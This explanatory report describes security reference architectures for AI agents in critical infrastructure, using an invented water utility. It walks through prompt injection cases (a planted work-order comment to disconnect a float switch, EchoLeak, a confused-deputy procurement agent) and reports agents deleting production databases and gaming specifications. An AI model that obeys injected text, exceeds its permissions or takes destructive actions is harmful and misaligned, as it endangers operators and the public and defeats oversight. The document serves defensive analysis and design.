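# Security reference architectures for autonomous AI agents in critical infrastructure

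## AI agents, industrial control and the rules that protect it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through tools, with little or no human direction between steps. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger health, safety, the economy or national security, such as power, water, hospitals and payments. Companies have begun using agents in these systems, and security agencies and researchers have begun publishing reference architectures to constrain the agents. A reference architecture is a reusable plan that defines which components a system needs, what each may do and where the trust boundaries are.

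These architectures have to combine software security and industrial control, two fields whose engineers work rather differently. Software security engineers mostly protect data, and they patch and reboot systems often. Industrial control engineers keep pumps and turbines running without hurting anyone, and they schedule even a short outage days or weeks ahead.

### How an agent works

The running example is an invented water utility. Its storage tank has an area of 500 square metres. The water is 4.0 m deep and must not exceed 4.8 m, so the tank has room for another 400 cubic metres. The utility runs an agent that reads tank levels and power prices, proposes pump schedules (fill the tank when electricity is cheap, let it drain when it is expensive) and opens work orders for the maintenance crew.

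The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. The model is usually a large language model, which on its own can only take in and produce text, and the scaffolding turns that text into actions.

The publication of the next day's power prices might trigger a run of the utility's agent. The scaffolding gathers the agent's instructions, the prices, the current tank level and notes from earlier runs, and sends them to the model as one long text. The model outputs a request for a demand forecast. The scaffolding fetches the forecast, adds it to the text and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the model produces a finished schedule, or a request for a work order on a pump that draws too much current. The scaffolding then passes the result to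 the utility's other software.

In May 2026, ASD's ACSC, the cyber security centre of Australia's signals intelligence agency, wrote guidance with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance lists much the same parts: a model, tools, outside data, memory, a goal and a set of privileges. NIST also sorts an agent's tools into those for perceiving, reasoning and acting. The tank reading is for perceiving, a demand simulation for reasoning and the work-order form for acting.

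An agent's privileges, or permissions, deserve the most attention because they limit the damage it can do. An agent that is only allowed to read and propose can mislead the people who rely on it. The same agent, with the same model, can also overflow a tank if it is allowed to command pumps.

A chatbot and an agent may run on the same model. A person reads the chatbot's answer and decides what to do, while the scaffolding carries out the agent's answer directly.

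Pumps have run automatically for decades, so the more important contrast here is between AI agents and fixed automation. A conventional controller follows a program written by an engineer, often in ladder logic, a notation that resembles a wiring diagram. The program might start a pump when the water falls to one level and stop it at another. Given the same inputs and internal state, the controller does the same thing every time, and an engineer can test each branch of the program before the pump runs.

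Language models give no such assurance. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, notes that engineers usually build randomness into these models, so the same input does not always produce the same response. Reducing the randomness only partly helps, because the text around a request also changes from run to run. ASD's ACSC lists both causes when it warns that identical prompts can lead to different actions. Agents also accept vague goals, such as "keep pumping costs low", that a conventional controller could not use. This freedom makes an agent useful here, but it also makes the agent hard to test. A hundred good schedules are evidence that the next one will be good, but they don't guarantee it. That is the basic reason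 to put some protections outside the agent, in components whose behaviour engineers can check.

### Controllers, supervisory systems and the Purdue levels

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes, whereas information technology (IT) handles data. According to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), all sixteen sectors that the US government classes as critical use OT, including finance and health care. A bank, for example, uses it to control the cooling and door locks in its data centre.

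The basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical quantity and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a set point, the target that an operator has chosen, and works out a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, makes the correction, and the sensor measures again. According to NIST, each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes. At the water utility, an ultrasonic sensor reads the tank level, a controller at the pumping station compares it with the set point, and the pump motor starts or stops.

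Controllers come in a few forms. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that runs a machine or a local process. A remote terminal unit (RTU) does similar work at distant sites and reports back over radio, cellular, satellite or fibre links. IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* lists water networks, pipelines and electrical substations as typical sites. Large single-site plants, such as refineries, tend to use a distributed control system (DCS), which coordinates many controllers.

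A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system oversees the controllers of a spread-out network. Its server polls each field site for readings at fixed intervals (every 5 or 60 seconds, in NIST's example), shows them to operators on screens and sends new set points, or target values, back to the controllers. Each controller regulates its equipment to meet whatever set point it receives, so software can move water by changing a set point in the SCADA system, without directly accessing a pump or its controller.

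Engineers commonly describe this arrangement with the Purdue model, which sorts an industrial network into levels by distance from the physical process. The descriptions below follow CISA's version.

| Purdue level | What sits there | At the invented water utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pump motors, valves |
| 1 | Local controllers: PLCs and RTUs | Controller at the pumping station |
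| 2 | Local supervision: SCADA, DCS, operator screens | SCADA server and control-room screens |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision: historians (databases of past readings) and production management | Record of tank levels and flows |
| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Work orders, power prices, email |

The utility's agent needs data from both ends of this table, since tank levels originate at level 0 and prices arrive at the top. CISA reports that language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, often using data that operators have exported from lower levels.

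Practices that work well in IT can do harm in OT. NIST puts the usual life of an IT component at three to five years and that of an OT component at 10 to 15, sometimes longer, so many controllers lack the memory for modern security software. Office staff can reboot a frozen server, but rebooting a controller in the middle of a process may stop the process. At a December 2026 event covered in MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate said that security fixes must not run automatically, because they could interrupt the supply of clean water to a military base. Leaving OT alone isn't safe either. At the same event, Mischa Beckett of the contractor GDIT described cyberattacks on water systems across the American Midwest in the summer of 2026, which she said were attributed to Iran.

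### Functional safety

CISA and NIST use "security" to mean protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems. Functional safety means protecting people and equipment from physical harm caused by a malfunctioning control system. Its main international standard is IEC 61508. Security and safety can conflict. For example, a lock that keeps intruders out of a control screen may also keep an operator out during an emergency. Under NIST's rule for such conflicts, any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable.

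For the most dangerous processes, engineers add a safety instrumented system with its own sensors, logic and actuators. Its only function is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. In the traditional design, it shares nothing with the ordinary control system, so a failure in that system cannot disable it. NIST notes that some newer products let the two systems communicate or combine them in a single device, which makes information easier to share but reduces their separation.

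These systems typically protect chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. A water utility may well use something simpler, such as a float switch in the tank that cuts power to the pumps before the water reaches 4.8 m. The switch responds to the water level and does not process text, so it works the same way whether the command to keep pumping came from a tired operator, a faulty controller or an AI agent. CISA and its partners similarly say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

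### Risk models, prompt injection, least privilege and zero trust

A risk model is an agreed list or structure of what can go wrong. Designers use it to decide which protections a system needs. Risk here combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. One such model, from ASD's ACSC, sorts the risks of agents into five categories.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text an AI model reads, so that the model follows them. It works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In an example from ASD's ACSC, a phishing email causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. At the water utility, a sentence in the comment field of an old work order could manipulate the agent in the same way, if the agent reads old work orders before opening new ones.

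Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. An incident at the software company PocketOS in May 2026 shows what can happen without it. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, an agent on a routine task ran into mismatched credentials and deleted the company's entire production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without user confirmation. No attacker was involved, and without that permission the agent's command would have failed with an error.

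Zero trust is a security approach that checks every request, wherever it comes from. A command from inside the plant's own network gets the same scrutiny as one from the internet, because an intruder may already be inside. The US Department of Defense published a reference architecture for zero trust in 2022, well before agents were a concern. However, CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) states that a blanket application of IT-style zero trust to OT is "neither reasonable nor feasible". Many old devices keep hardly any logs, and a routine security scan can knock some of them offline. The US National Security Agency issued its own zero-trust guidance for OT in October 2026, and MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* likewise reports that older and specialised equipment may not support the controls that office systems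 use.

### How far adoption has gone

Good counts of agents in critical infrastructure are scarce. ASD's ACSC writes that such systems "increasingly operate" across critical infrastructure and defence, but gives no figure. The closest thing to a measurement is a survey by the analyst firm Takepoint Research, whose results Nozomi Networks (2026) announced in July. Of the respondents, 5.0% had agentic AI in production for OT security and another 16.2% were running a pilot or proof of concept. Only 11.9% had drawn up and checked a formal map of the AI decisions that could affect a physical process, a safety system or the continuity of operations.

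Nozomi Networks and BlastWave, which both sell OT security products, sponsored Takepoint Research's *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026* (2026) alongside the trade publication Industrial Cyber. The announcement gives no number of respondents. The question about agentic AI covered its use "for any OT security function", such as watching a network for intruders. It did not cover agents that schedule pumps, for example, so the 5.0% figure is not an estimate of how many operators let agents near a physical process. The mapping question was wider and covered any AI-driven decision in the respondent's OT environment. Some of the 88% without a map may have no such decisions to record, which makes that figure slightly less alarming. Still, only 7.6% of respondents were very confident in the protection of their AI tools because they had tested it.

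Much higher figures are in circulation, but they are not specific to AI agents. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026) surveyed more than 1,000 respondents in 19 countries and found 61% actively deploying AI in industrial environments and 20% at a mature scale, according to an account on longform.social. Those figures cover all industrial AI, so they would include a camera system that spots faulty parts on a conveyor, even though it has no goal or plan.

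Vendors intend to go further. On 21 October 2026, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced a joint effort to develop agents for industrial plants, starting with control system monitoring, cybersecurity and energy saving. Chemical Processing reports that the agents would "recommend or initiate corrective actions" while staff keep control of critical decisions. These are intended uses. The deployment the companies cite, at the Chilean pulp and paper producer CMPC, is a monitoring system that predates the agents by three years.

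The words "or initiate" matter because ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and a corrective action in a running plant can easily be both risky and sensitive. The water utility's agent already initiates action in a small way by sending work orders straight to the crew, although someone must accept its pump schedules.

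## What the shared risk models count as a risk

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to give agents only low-risk tasks, so a utility that follows this advice must first decide what counts as a risk. Several published models could help. They share vocabulary, but some list attackers' methods while others start with damage to a plant. As a result, an accident described in detail in one model may have no entry in another.

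### Five categories from six agencies

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, from ASD's ACSC and its partners, lists five categories of risk: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. CISA (2026) announced the document on 1 May.

Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when someone else can exploit that access. The agencies give the example of a procurement agent that approves purchases and writes to vendors. For convenience, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews that access only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and sends the agent carefully worded requests. In response, the agent changes contracts and approves payments that the attacker could not have accessed directly.

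Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. Every access check passes because the payment system checks only that the procurement agent is allowed to approve payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent doing its usual work. An attacker can get much the same result by stealing an agent's keys, which is easier when several agents share a key that never changes.

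Design and configuration risks come from choices that engineers make before the agent starts work. In the agencies' example, a customer-support system checks permissions at start-up and then reuses the stored result. An attacker who compromises a third-party scheduling component can keep using that result for requests that the system should check individually. Because the system is poorly segmented, the attacker also reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

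An agent can also stay within its permissions and still do something its designers did not want, which the agencies class as a behaviour risk. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require reboots. AI researchers call this specification gaming. The same category includes deception by the agent and manipulation by attackers through prompt injection or poisoned training data.

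Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and outside services. A small flaw in how agents hand over tasks can make them keep replanning the same work until the system runs short of computing power. ASD's ACSC warns that agents choose persuasively described tools more often, so a persuasive description may be enough to get them to use a malicious one.

Accountability risks make the other failures harder to explain. When several agents contribute to a decision and their logs are long, repetitive and scattered, investigators struggle to find which component caused a failure such as a wrong payment.

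These categories overlap. The procurement agent has too much access (privilege), its owner checked that access only once (configuration), and investigators are misled by its logs (accountability), yet the agencies file the whole scenario under privilege. The five headings are useful prompts for a design review but would be poor for counting incidents, because two analysts could easily file the same event differently.

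### The risk table for operational technology

In their December 2025 guidance on AI in OT, CISA and ASD's ACSC instead use a table to pair ten risks with their effects on operations, such as lost availability, threats to functional safety and slower recovery.

Model drift, a typical entry, occurs when a model becomes less accurate because the process no longer resembles its training data. If a new housing estate raises evening demand, the water utility's forecast may stay too low until someone retrains the model, and the tank will run emptier than the schedule predicts. This can happen without an attack or a permission error. The entry on data quality covers the difficulty of collecting consistent readings from scattered sites. Gathering the readings in one place helps the model, but it also helps an attacker plan a precise attack on the plant.

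The table also covers the effect of AI on operators. False alarms distract them and can cause needless shutdowns or further mistakes. But operators who depend on an AI system may miss whatever it misses, and they gradually lose the skill to run the plant by hand. Reducing false alarms may well increase this dependence, so the table's ten entries are not independent. Under reliability, the agencies list fabricated information that could lead to unsafe conditions, damaged equipment or halted production.

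The guidance applies this thinking to a hypothetical AI system meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The main risk is that the company replaces equipment too early. The requirements include a low false alarm rate and an 80% cap on network bandwidth, both of which an engineer can test.

The table covers AI in general, from small predictive models to agents, and has no row for excessive permissions. The cybersecurity row briefly mentions access control and prompt injection. A utility that relied on this table alone could spend months on drift and overlook that its agent sends orders to the crew without review.

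### OWASP, ATLAS and MAESTRO

Three models from outside government divide the subject by type of threat, by the attacker's aims and by layer of the system.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a volunteer community known for its lists of software weaknesses. Its *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* describes 17 threats and guides readers to them through questions about the agent, such as whether it plans its own steps or relies on stored memory. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks: hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and privileges, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploited human trust and rogue agents. It names an incident for six of the ten. One is EchoLeak, in which hidden instructions in an email could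 make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data.

Most of OWASP's entries describe attacks, but a few cover failures that can happen without one. Threat T7, for example, covers an agent that misinterprets its goal without any malicious input. The top ten is less consistent about whether a risk needs an attacker. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) defines rogue agents as compromised or malicious in one place and as misaligned or compromised in another. Its example is a coding agent on the Replit platform that invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database, with no attacker involved. None of the 17 threat descriptions mentions a physical process.

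MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, produces ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE (2026) arranges it by tactics, which are an attacker's aims, such as gaining access to an AI model. Techniques are the methods for achieving those aims. Akamai's *What Is MITRE ATLAS and How Do Security Teams Use It?* lists prompt injection as AML.T0051. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS had 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. In May, MITRE (2026) reported that its Secure AI project had added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques while extending ATLAS to agents and language models.

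In the same month, ASD's ACSC wrote that ATLAS and OWASP's older list for language models may miss attacks specific to agents. That criticism now looks weaker for ATLAS, because *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a review of several frameworks, names the exploitation of trust between agents as one of ATLAS's strongest areas.

A larger gap is that ATLAS covers only risks that involve an adversary. So does the draft NIST taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), which sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, while MITRE lists attacks on industrial equipment in ATT&CK, an older catalogue with a separate part for control systems. The October release notes in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) list campaigns against US water utilities, but the new AI techniques are in the part of ATT&CK for business networks.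 An analyst tracing an attack from a poisoned work order to a pump has to combine these catalogues by hand.

MAESTRO divides an agent system into layers, and analysts look for threats in each one. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), it covers models, data flows, orchestration (the software that coordinates the agent's steps), infrastructure and governance. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) applies MAESTRO to an agent that monitors a computer network. It argues that analysts cannot use older methods, including OWASP's list for language models, to trace a threat through memory, planning and the use of tools. The paper predates the agentic top ten, so this criticism may not apply to that list.

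*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) combines several of these views. It describes threats with four sets of labels, T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩: the affected surfaces (S), the trust boundaries involved (B), the security properties violated (P) and the agent architectures that researchers have tested (A). A poisoned work order would affect the agent's input data, cross the boundary between the order database and the agent, and violate integrity. The labels do not include the sequence of events, so they cannot show how a sentence in a database led to work in the field.

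### Control incidents and the problem of the unknown author

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* introduced the term "control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and they serve to define the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action, so actions directed by an attacker don't count. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

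The agencies treat an action as instructed if a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor in the model produced it, so they do not count that action as the primary cause of a control incident. They also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. A control incident may have nothing to do with hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators. The document's ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, though they may also apply to those that deploy them.

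There is a sensible case for the split, because a company whose agent broke its limits unprompted has to examine the model and its training, while one whose agent obeyed a planted instruction has to find the text and whoever planted it.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the document leaves victims exposed. A separate objection to the definition is that responders often cannot tell at the time whether an agent acted on an attacker's instruction.

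As a test case, suppose the water utility's agent opens a work order to disconnect the float switch, the tank's last protection against overfilling, and the crew carries it out. The logs record that the agent had read an old order with the comment "Switch trips too early, disconnect before night filling." An attacker may have planted the comment through a contractor's stolen account, or the contractor may have written it in good faith for a single night when a colleague was watching the tank.

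Whether this event counts as a control incident depends on the intentions of whoever wrote the comment, which the logs do not record. If an attacker wrote it, the agent followed an adversarial source, and the event does not count. If the contractor wrote it, nobody told the agent to have the switch disconnected this time, so the event probably does count. The comment, the logs and the new order would be identical in both cases.

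Evidence from practitioners partly supports the objection. NIST held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants found ordinary monitoring may miss prompt injection, changes in model behaviour or unauthorised agent actions. Investigators also have trouble reproducing an incident, because the system may respond differently the next time. These are participants' views and include no count of how frequently responders get the cause wrong, so "often" remains a judgement.

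Companies that test agents can apply the definition more easily than a utility can, because they largely choose what their agents read, while a utility's agent reads text from contractors and suppliers. The definition still works for classifying incidents after an investigation, as the phrase "primary cause" suggests. It is a poor guide during the first hour of an incident, when the crew must reconnect the switch and someone must suspend the agent, regardless of who wrote the comment.

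NIST may divide its general advice in a similar way. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harm through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's official name for AI. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering an incident-response guide with a Part A for cybersecurity incidents and a Part B for the rest. If the two parts prescribed different first steps, a utility would need to know the cause of an incident before it could tell which steps to follow.

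The distinction could also affect who pays for an incident. National Law Review expects the new definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. If an insurance policy covered only control incidents, the utility and its insurer could dispute a claim based on who typed the comment.

Other definitions depend less on who gave the instruction. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) assumes that incidents are inevitable and evaluates AI systems by observability (whether staff can see what the system is doing) and controllability (whether they can contain it). It warns that without these, staff may misjudge the scope of an incident and shut down far more than necessary. At the water utility, staff would ask whether they can see why the agent opened the order and whether they can stop its other orders while pumping continues. They can answer both questions without knowing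 who wrote the comment.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) also defines loss of control by the failure of human oversight. The definition does not exclude cases caused by injected instructions, but it requires an autonomous, general-purpose AI and potentially catastrophic consequences, which an overflowing tank would probably not have.

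### One failure under each model

The classifications below apply each model to the float-switch order.

| Model | If an attacker planted the comment | If the contractor wrote it in good faith | What the model misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASD's ACSC: five categories | Behaviour (prompt injection) and privilege | Behaviour (misread intent) and privilege | How serious the physical result could be |
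| CISA and ASD's ACSC: OT table | Cybersecurity | Reliability, and the crew's dependency on AI | The agent's permission to send orders without review |
| OWASP: 17 threats | T6, goal manipulation | T7, misaligned behaviour | The pumps, the switch and the water |
| MITRE: ATLAS | AML.T0051, prompt injection | No entry | Failures without an attacker |
| MAESTRO | Data flows and orchestration | The same layers | The effect on the tank |
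| Japan AISI: two criteria | Could staff see the cause and contain the agent? | The same questions | What kind of failure it was |
| NIST, NSA and CISA: control incident | Not a control incident | Probably a control incident | Actions caused by injected instructions |

Some of these matches are loose. T7, for example, mainly concerns agents that adopt harmful strategies, whereas this agent trusted an old note. The OT table comes closest to linking the comment to the water, because its cybersecurity row mentions manipulated data that bypass functional safety measures, but it doesn't describe the steps in between. A utility would need the OT table and at least one of the agent-specific models to cover the whole event.

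ASD's ACSC recommends another method for such gaps, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), because many failures of agent systems emerge from interactions between components that each work as designed. In STPA, an analyst starts with the losses to prevent and works back to the commands that could cause them. For the utility, one loss is an overflowing tank, and "disconnect the float switch while the pumps can run" is an unsafe command whoever sends it. The analyst can identify that command as unsafe without knowing anything about who wrote the comment.

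### Categories without likelihoods

None of these models includes an estimate of how likely any failure is. ASD's ACSC tells organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but leaves the estimates to them. The OT table has no frequencies either.

Several of the models contain grades or scores that a reader could mistake for likelihoods. Since September 2025, MITRE has graded ATLAS techniques by the strength of the evidence for them. A technique graded "feasible" has worked in a research or academic setting, but it may be common or very rare in practice. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* similarly notes that a documented threat may never have worked against a real agent. Sotiropoulos and colleagues refer to a scoring standard for AI vulnerabilities, but a severity score measures how bad a weakness is, not how often attackers use it. NIST, NSA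 and CISA ask organisations to score the severity of control incidents, but they leave a common scale to future work.

*Securing Agentic AI* takes the most quantitative approach, ranking the threats to its network-monitoring agent. The ranking can help that agent's owner decide what to fix first, but a water utility can't infer much from it about the risks of a different agent with different tools.

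The missing figures are hard to obtain. Calculating a failure rate requires counting both the failures and the tasks that agents have performed, and even the number of agents in use is uncertain.

A utility's own records give only a weak estimate of how often its agent will make a dangerous mistake. Suppose the agent has opened 1,000 work orders without one. If every order carries the same independent chance *p* of such a mistake, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^1000. That probability is about 5% or more for any *p* up to 0.003, so the utility cannot confidently rule out a rate of three dangerous orders per thousand, which would mean six a year at 2,000 orders a year. Attackers make the estimate even less reliable because they choose their timing and wording, so the orders no longer all carry the same risk.

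Consequences are easier to estimate. The utility knows that its tank has room for 400 cubic metres, how fast the pumps fill it and what stands downhill. It can rank the agent's possible actions by the harm each could do, and an order to disconnect the float switch belongs near the top of that list.

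## How published architectures contain an agent

A utility that has ranked its agent's possible actions by harm still needs a way to stop the worst ones. The published architectures generally place these protections in components that the model cannot alter by producing text, because the model may be wrong or under an attacker's control.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) takes the strongest form of this assumption. In its threat model, a successful prompt injection gives the attacker full control over which tools the agent calls and with what arguments, and the defences must still hold. The model also covers errors, such as an agent that keeps restarting a service when the fault is in a database elsewhere. The same protections apply in both cases, so the system can block the order without anyone first working out who wrote the comment about the float switch.

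Specification gaming can also occur without an attacker, and ASD (2026) warned of it again in August. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD, 2026), the six-agency guidance from May, recommends constraints that agents cannot override, a central decision on each action and logs that agents cannot write to. It also recommends a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. That may help, but the second agent is also a model that reads text, so text that misleads the first agent may mislead it too.

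### Decision points and enforcement points

NIST's *Glossary* of zero-trust terms names the two main components. A policy decision point works out whether to grant a request by evaluating the rules that apply to it. A policy enforcement point sits in the request's path and carries out that decision by letting the request through or blocking it. A policy information point supplies facts that the decision needs and the request lacks. (Strictly, NIST splits the decision point again, into an engine that decides and an administrator that tells the enforcement point to open or close the connection.)

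Suppose the water utility's agent detects that pump 2 is drawing too much current and tries to have the crew inspect it. The trace below adapts Podala Narasimha's walkthrough of a service restart.

1. The model outputs a request to call the work-order tool, with the arguments "pump 2", "inspect motor" and "routine".
2. The scaffolding sends the request to a gateway, with a credential that identifies the agent. The network gives the agent no other route to the work-order system.
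3. The gateway, which is the enforcement point, checks the credential and holds the request. It passes the agent's identity, the tool and the arguments to the decision point.
4. The decision point looks up two more facts. The asset register lists pump 2 as ordinary equipment, and the agent has opened three orders today against a limit of ten. The rules allow the request.
5. The gateway forwards the request to a small tool server that holds the password for the work-order system. The agent never sees the password.
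6. The work-order system applies its own rules, creates the order and returns its number.
7. The gateway logs the request, the decision and the result in a store that the agent cannot write to. It then gives the agent the order number, labelled as data.

If the agent instead requests an order to disconnect the float switch, the gateway rejects the request at step 4, because the asset register lists the switch as a protective device and a rule bars the agent from opening orders on those. The rejection also goes into the log. A burst of rejections there is a strong sign that someone is attempting an injection.

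The rules can't catch a harmful instruction in a field they don't check. An order for pump 2 might carry the free-text note "while on site, disconnect the float switch". The gateway would let the order through because the asset is ordinary and the task is routine, and the crew could then act on the note. The utility could remove the free-text field or have a person review it. Podala Narasimha lists harmful actions that comply with policy among the risks the architecture leaves open.

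*guardscope* (2026) points out that a control can check only the actions that pass through it. The software around an agent can start a tool server as a local process, and code written by the agent can open a network connection directly, both without going through a gateway. *guardscope* counts 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect, so an engineer who installs a gateway still has to block or monitor the others.

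### Five planes and a single decision

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, starts from a weakness in gates that judge one request at a time. If an agent has permission to read a confidential report and to email a contractor, such a gate will approve both requests, which lets the agent leak the report to the contractor.

Tallam's architecture has four primitives, one of which is the division into five planes. The reasoning plane is the decision point and has access to the agent's plan, its session history and the source of its authority. The network, identity, endpoint (the machine or software environment where the action runs) and data planes enforce the decision. Companies already own most of the equipment for these four planes, such as firewalls and login systems, but today each system tends to apply its own rules to a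 partial view of the request. In this design, the reasoning plane decides once and sends an instruction to each of the other planes.

Tallam calls the next primitive stop-anywhere mediation. The reasoning plane can intervene when the agent forms a plan, retrieves information, picks a tool, fills in the arguments, commits the action or receives the result, and when the system seals the log record. Besides allowing or denying the action, it can pause it, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back what has already happened. In Tallam's worked example, an agent retrieves a quarterly financial report to summarise it. The reasoning plane allows the retrieval but removes the agent's permission to send anything outside the company for the rest of the session. It also rewrites the request so that personal details arrive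 as coded references.

The third primitive deals with agents that hand work to other agents. Tallam represents authority as a chain, from the person who started the task to the agent now acting. If Kᵢ is the set of permissions at step i, then each step may pass on only permissions that it holds, and the acting agent gets what the whole chain shares:

Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ and K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

At the water utility, a manager might hold permission to read tank levels, propose schedules, open work orders and approve overtime. The scheduling agent receives all of these except overtime approval, and passes only "read tank levels" to a forecasting agent. If a poisoned document takes over the forecasting agent, it still cannot make the agent open a work order. Each permission set is a subset of the one before it, so K*, the intersection of all the sets, normally equals the last one. Computing the full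 intersection still helps when a permission further up the chain has expired.

The last primitive is the log, which Tallam treats as evidence for an auditor. Each record is digitally signed and contains the chain of authority, the decision, the rules behind it, and a report from each enforcement plane.

Tallam tests the design on paper against seven threats. The middle column translates them to the water utility.

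| Threat | Possible form at the utility | Response in the architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | A comment in an old order tells the agent to disconnect the float switch | Refuse any planned step that the agent has no permission for |
| Tool chain abuse | The agent reads customer records, then emails a contractor | Remove the permission to send outside after the read |
| Connector overreach | A login meant for one pump's history opens the whole maintenance database | Restrict the search to what the task needs |
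| Approval evasion | The agent gets a pump shut down by calling it "maintenance" | Require approval for the effect, whatever the action's name |
| Delegation chain exploitation | The forecasting agent tries to open a work order | Apply K* |
| Audit opacity | Nobody can establish which comment led to an order | Keep signed, linked records |
| Workflow integrity loss | Many small, permitted changes leave no pump maintained all summer | Judge the plan's total effect, then escalate or roll back |

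Tallam also argues for four invariants, properties that should hold for every action, but does not formally prove them. Composed authority requires the reasoning plane to approve an action and each relevant enforcement plane to confirm its part. Mediation coverage puts the reasoning plane at all seven points. Bounded composite authority keeps every action within K*. Evidence sufficiency means the record shows who acted, with what authority, on what, under which rules and with what result.

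Two of these are weaker than they sound. Every agent framework exposes the point where an agent calls a tool, but few expose the point where it forms a plan. If a framework exposes only tool calls, coverage falls to one of seven points and the whole plan cannot be checked. The other weakness is in composed authority, where Tallam lets low-stakes actions go ahead before a slow plane has confirmed its part and relies on rollback if that plane then fails. Tallam acknowledges that rollback cannot recall an email, and it could not return spilled water to a tank either.

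Concentrating decisions in one reasoning plane also gives attackers an obvious target, since whoever controls that plane controls every decision. Tallam's remedy is to detect false decisions afterward. The same inputs always produce the same decision, so an auditor can find false ones by rerunning recorded decisions, provided the attacker has not also taken over the log.

Tallam built the policy engine and tested it with a simulated agent and simulated planes. In 5,000 random delegation chains, the engine's result always matched the formula, and it rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the delegator lacked. With 32 rules, an average decision took roughly 5 to 15 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the 100 milliseconds or more that an agent's action takes. These results show that the code follows its specification, but they are little evidence of how many real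 attacks the engine would stop, because the tests used scripted attacks and no language model.

Each record in the log contains a fingerprint of the one before, so deleting a record from the middle breaks the chain. Tallam deleted one record at random in each of 2,000 trials, and the chain alone exposed 88.2% of the deletions. The undetected deletions had all removed the final record, which no later record refers to. Detection rose to 100% when the system also stored the chain's endpoint separately. Random deletions are easier to detect than a targeted attack, because an attacker who wanted to hide the latest action would delete the final record every time, and the chain alone would never show it.

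### An untrusted tenant on Kubernetes

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs applications across a cluster of machines. Operations teams have begun to let agents read its logs, restart services and change settings. Podala Narasimha treats such an agent as a tenant who may be hostile, the way a hosting company treats an unknown customer. The design treats the cluster's control software, the gateway, the policy engines and the identity provider as trusted, but not the model, anything it reads or any code it writes.

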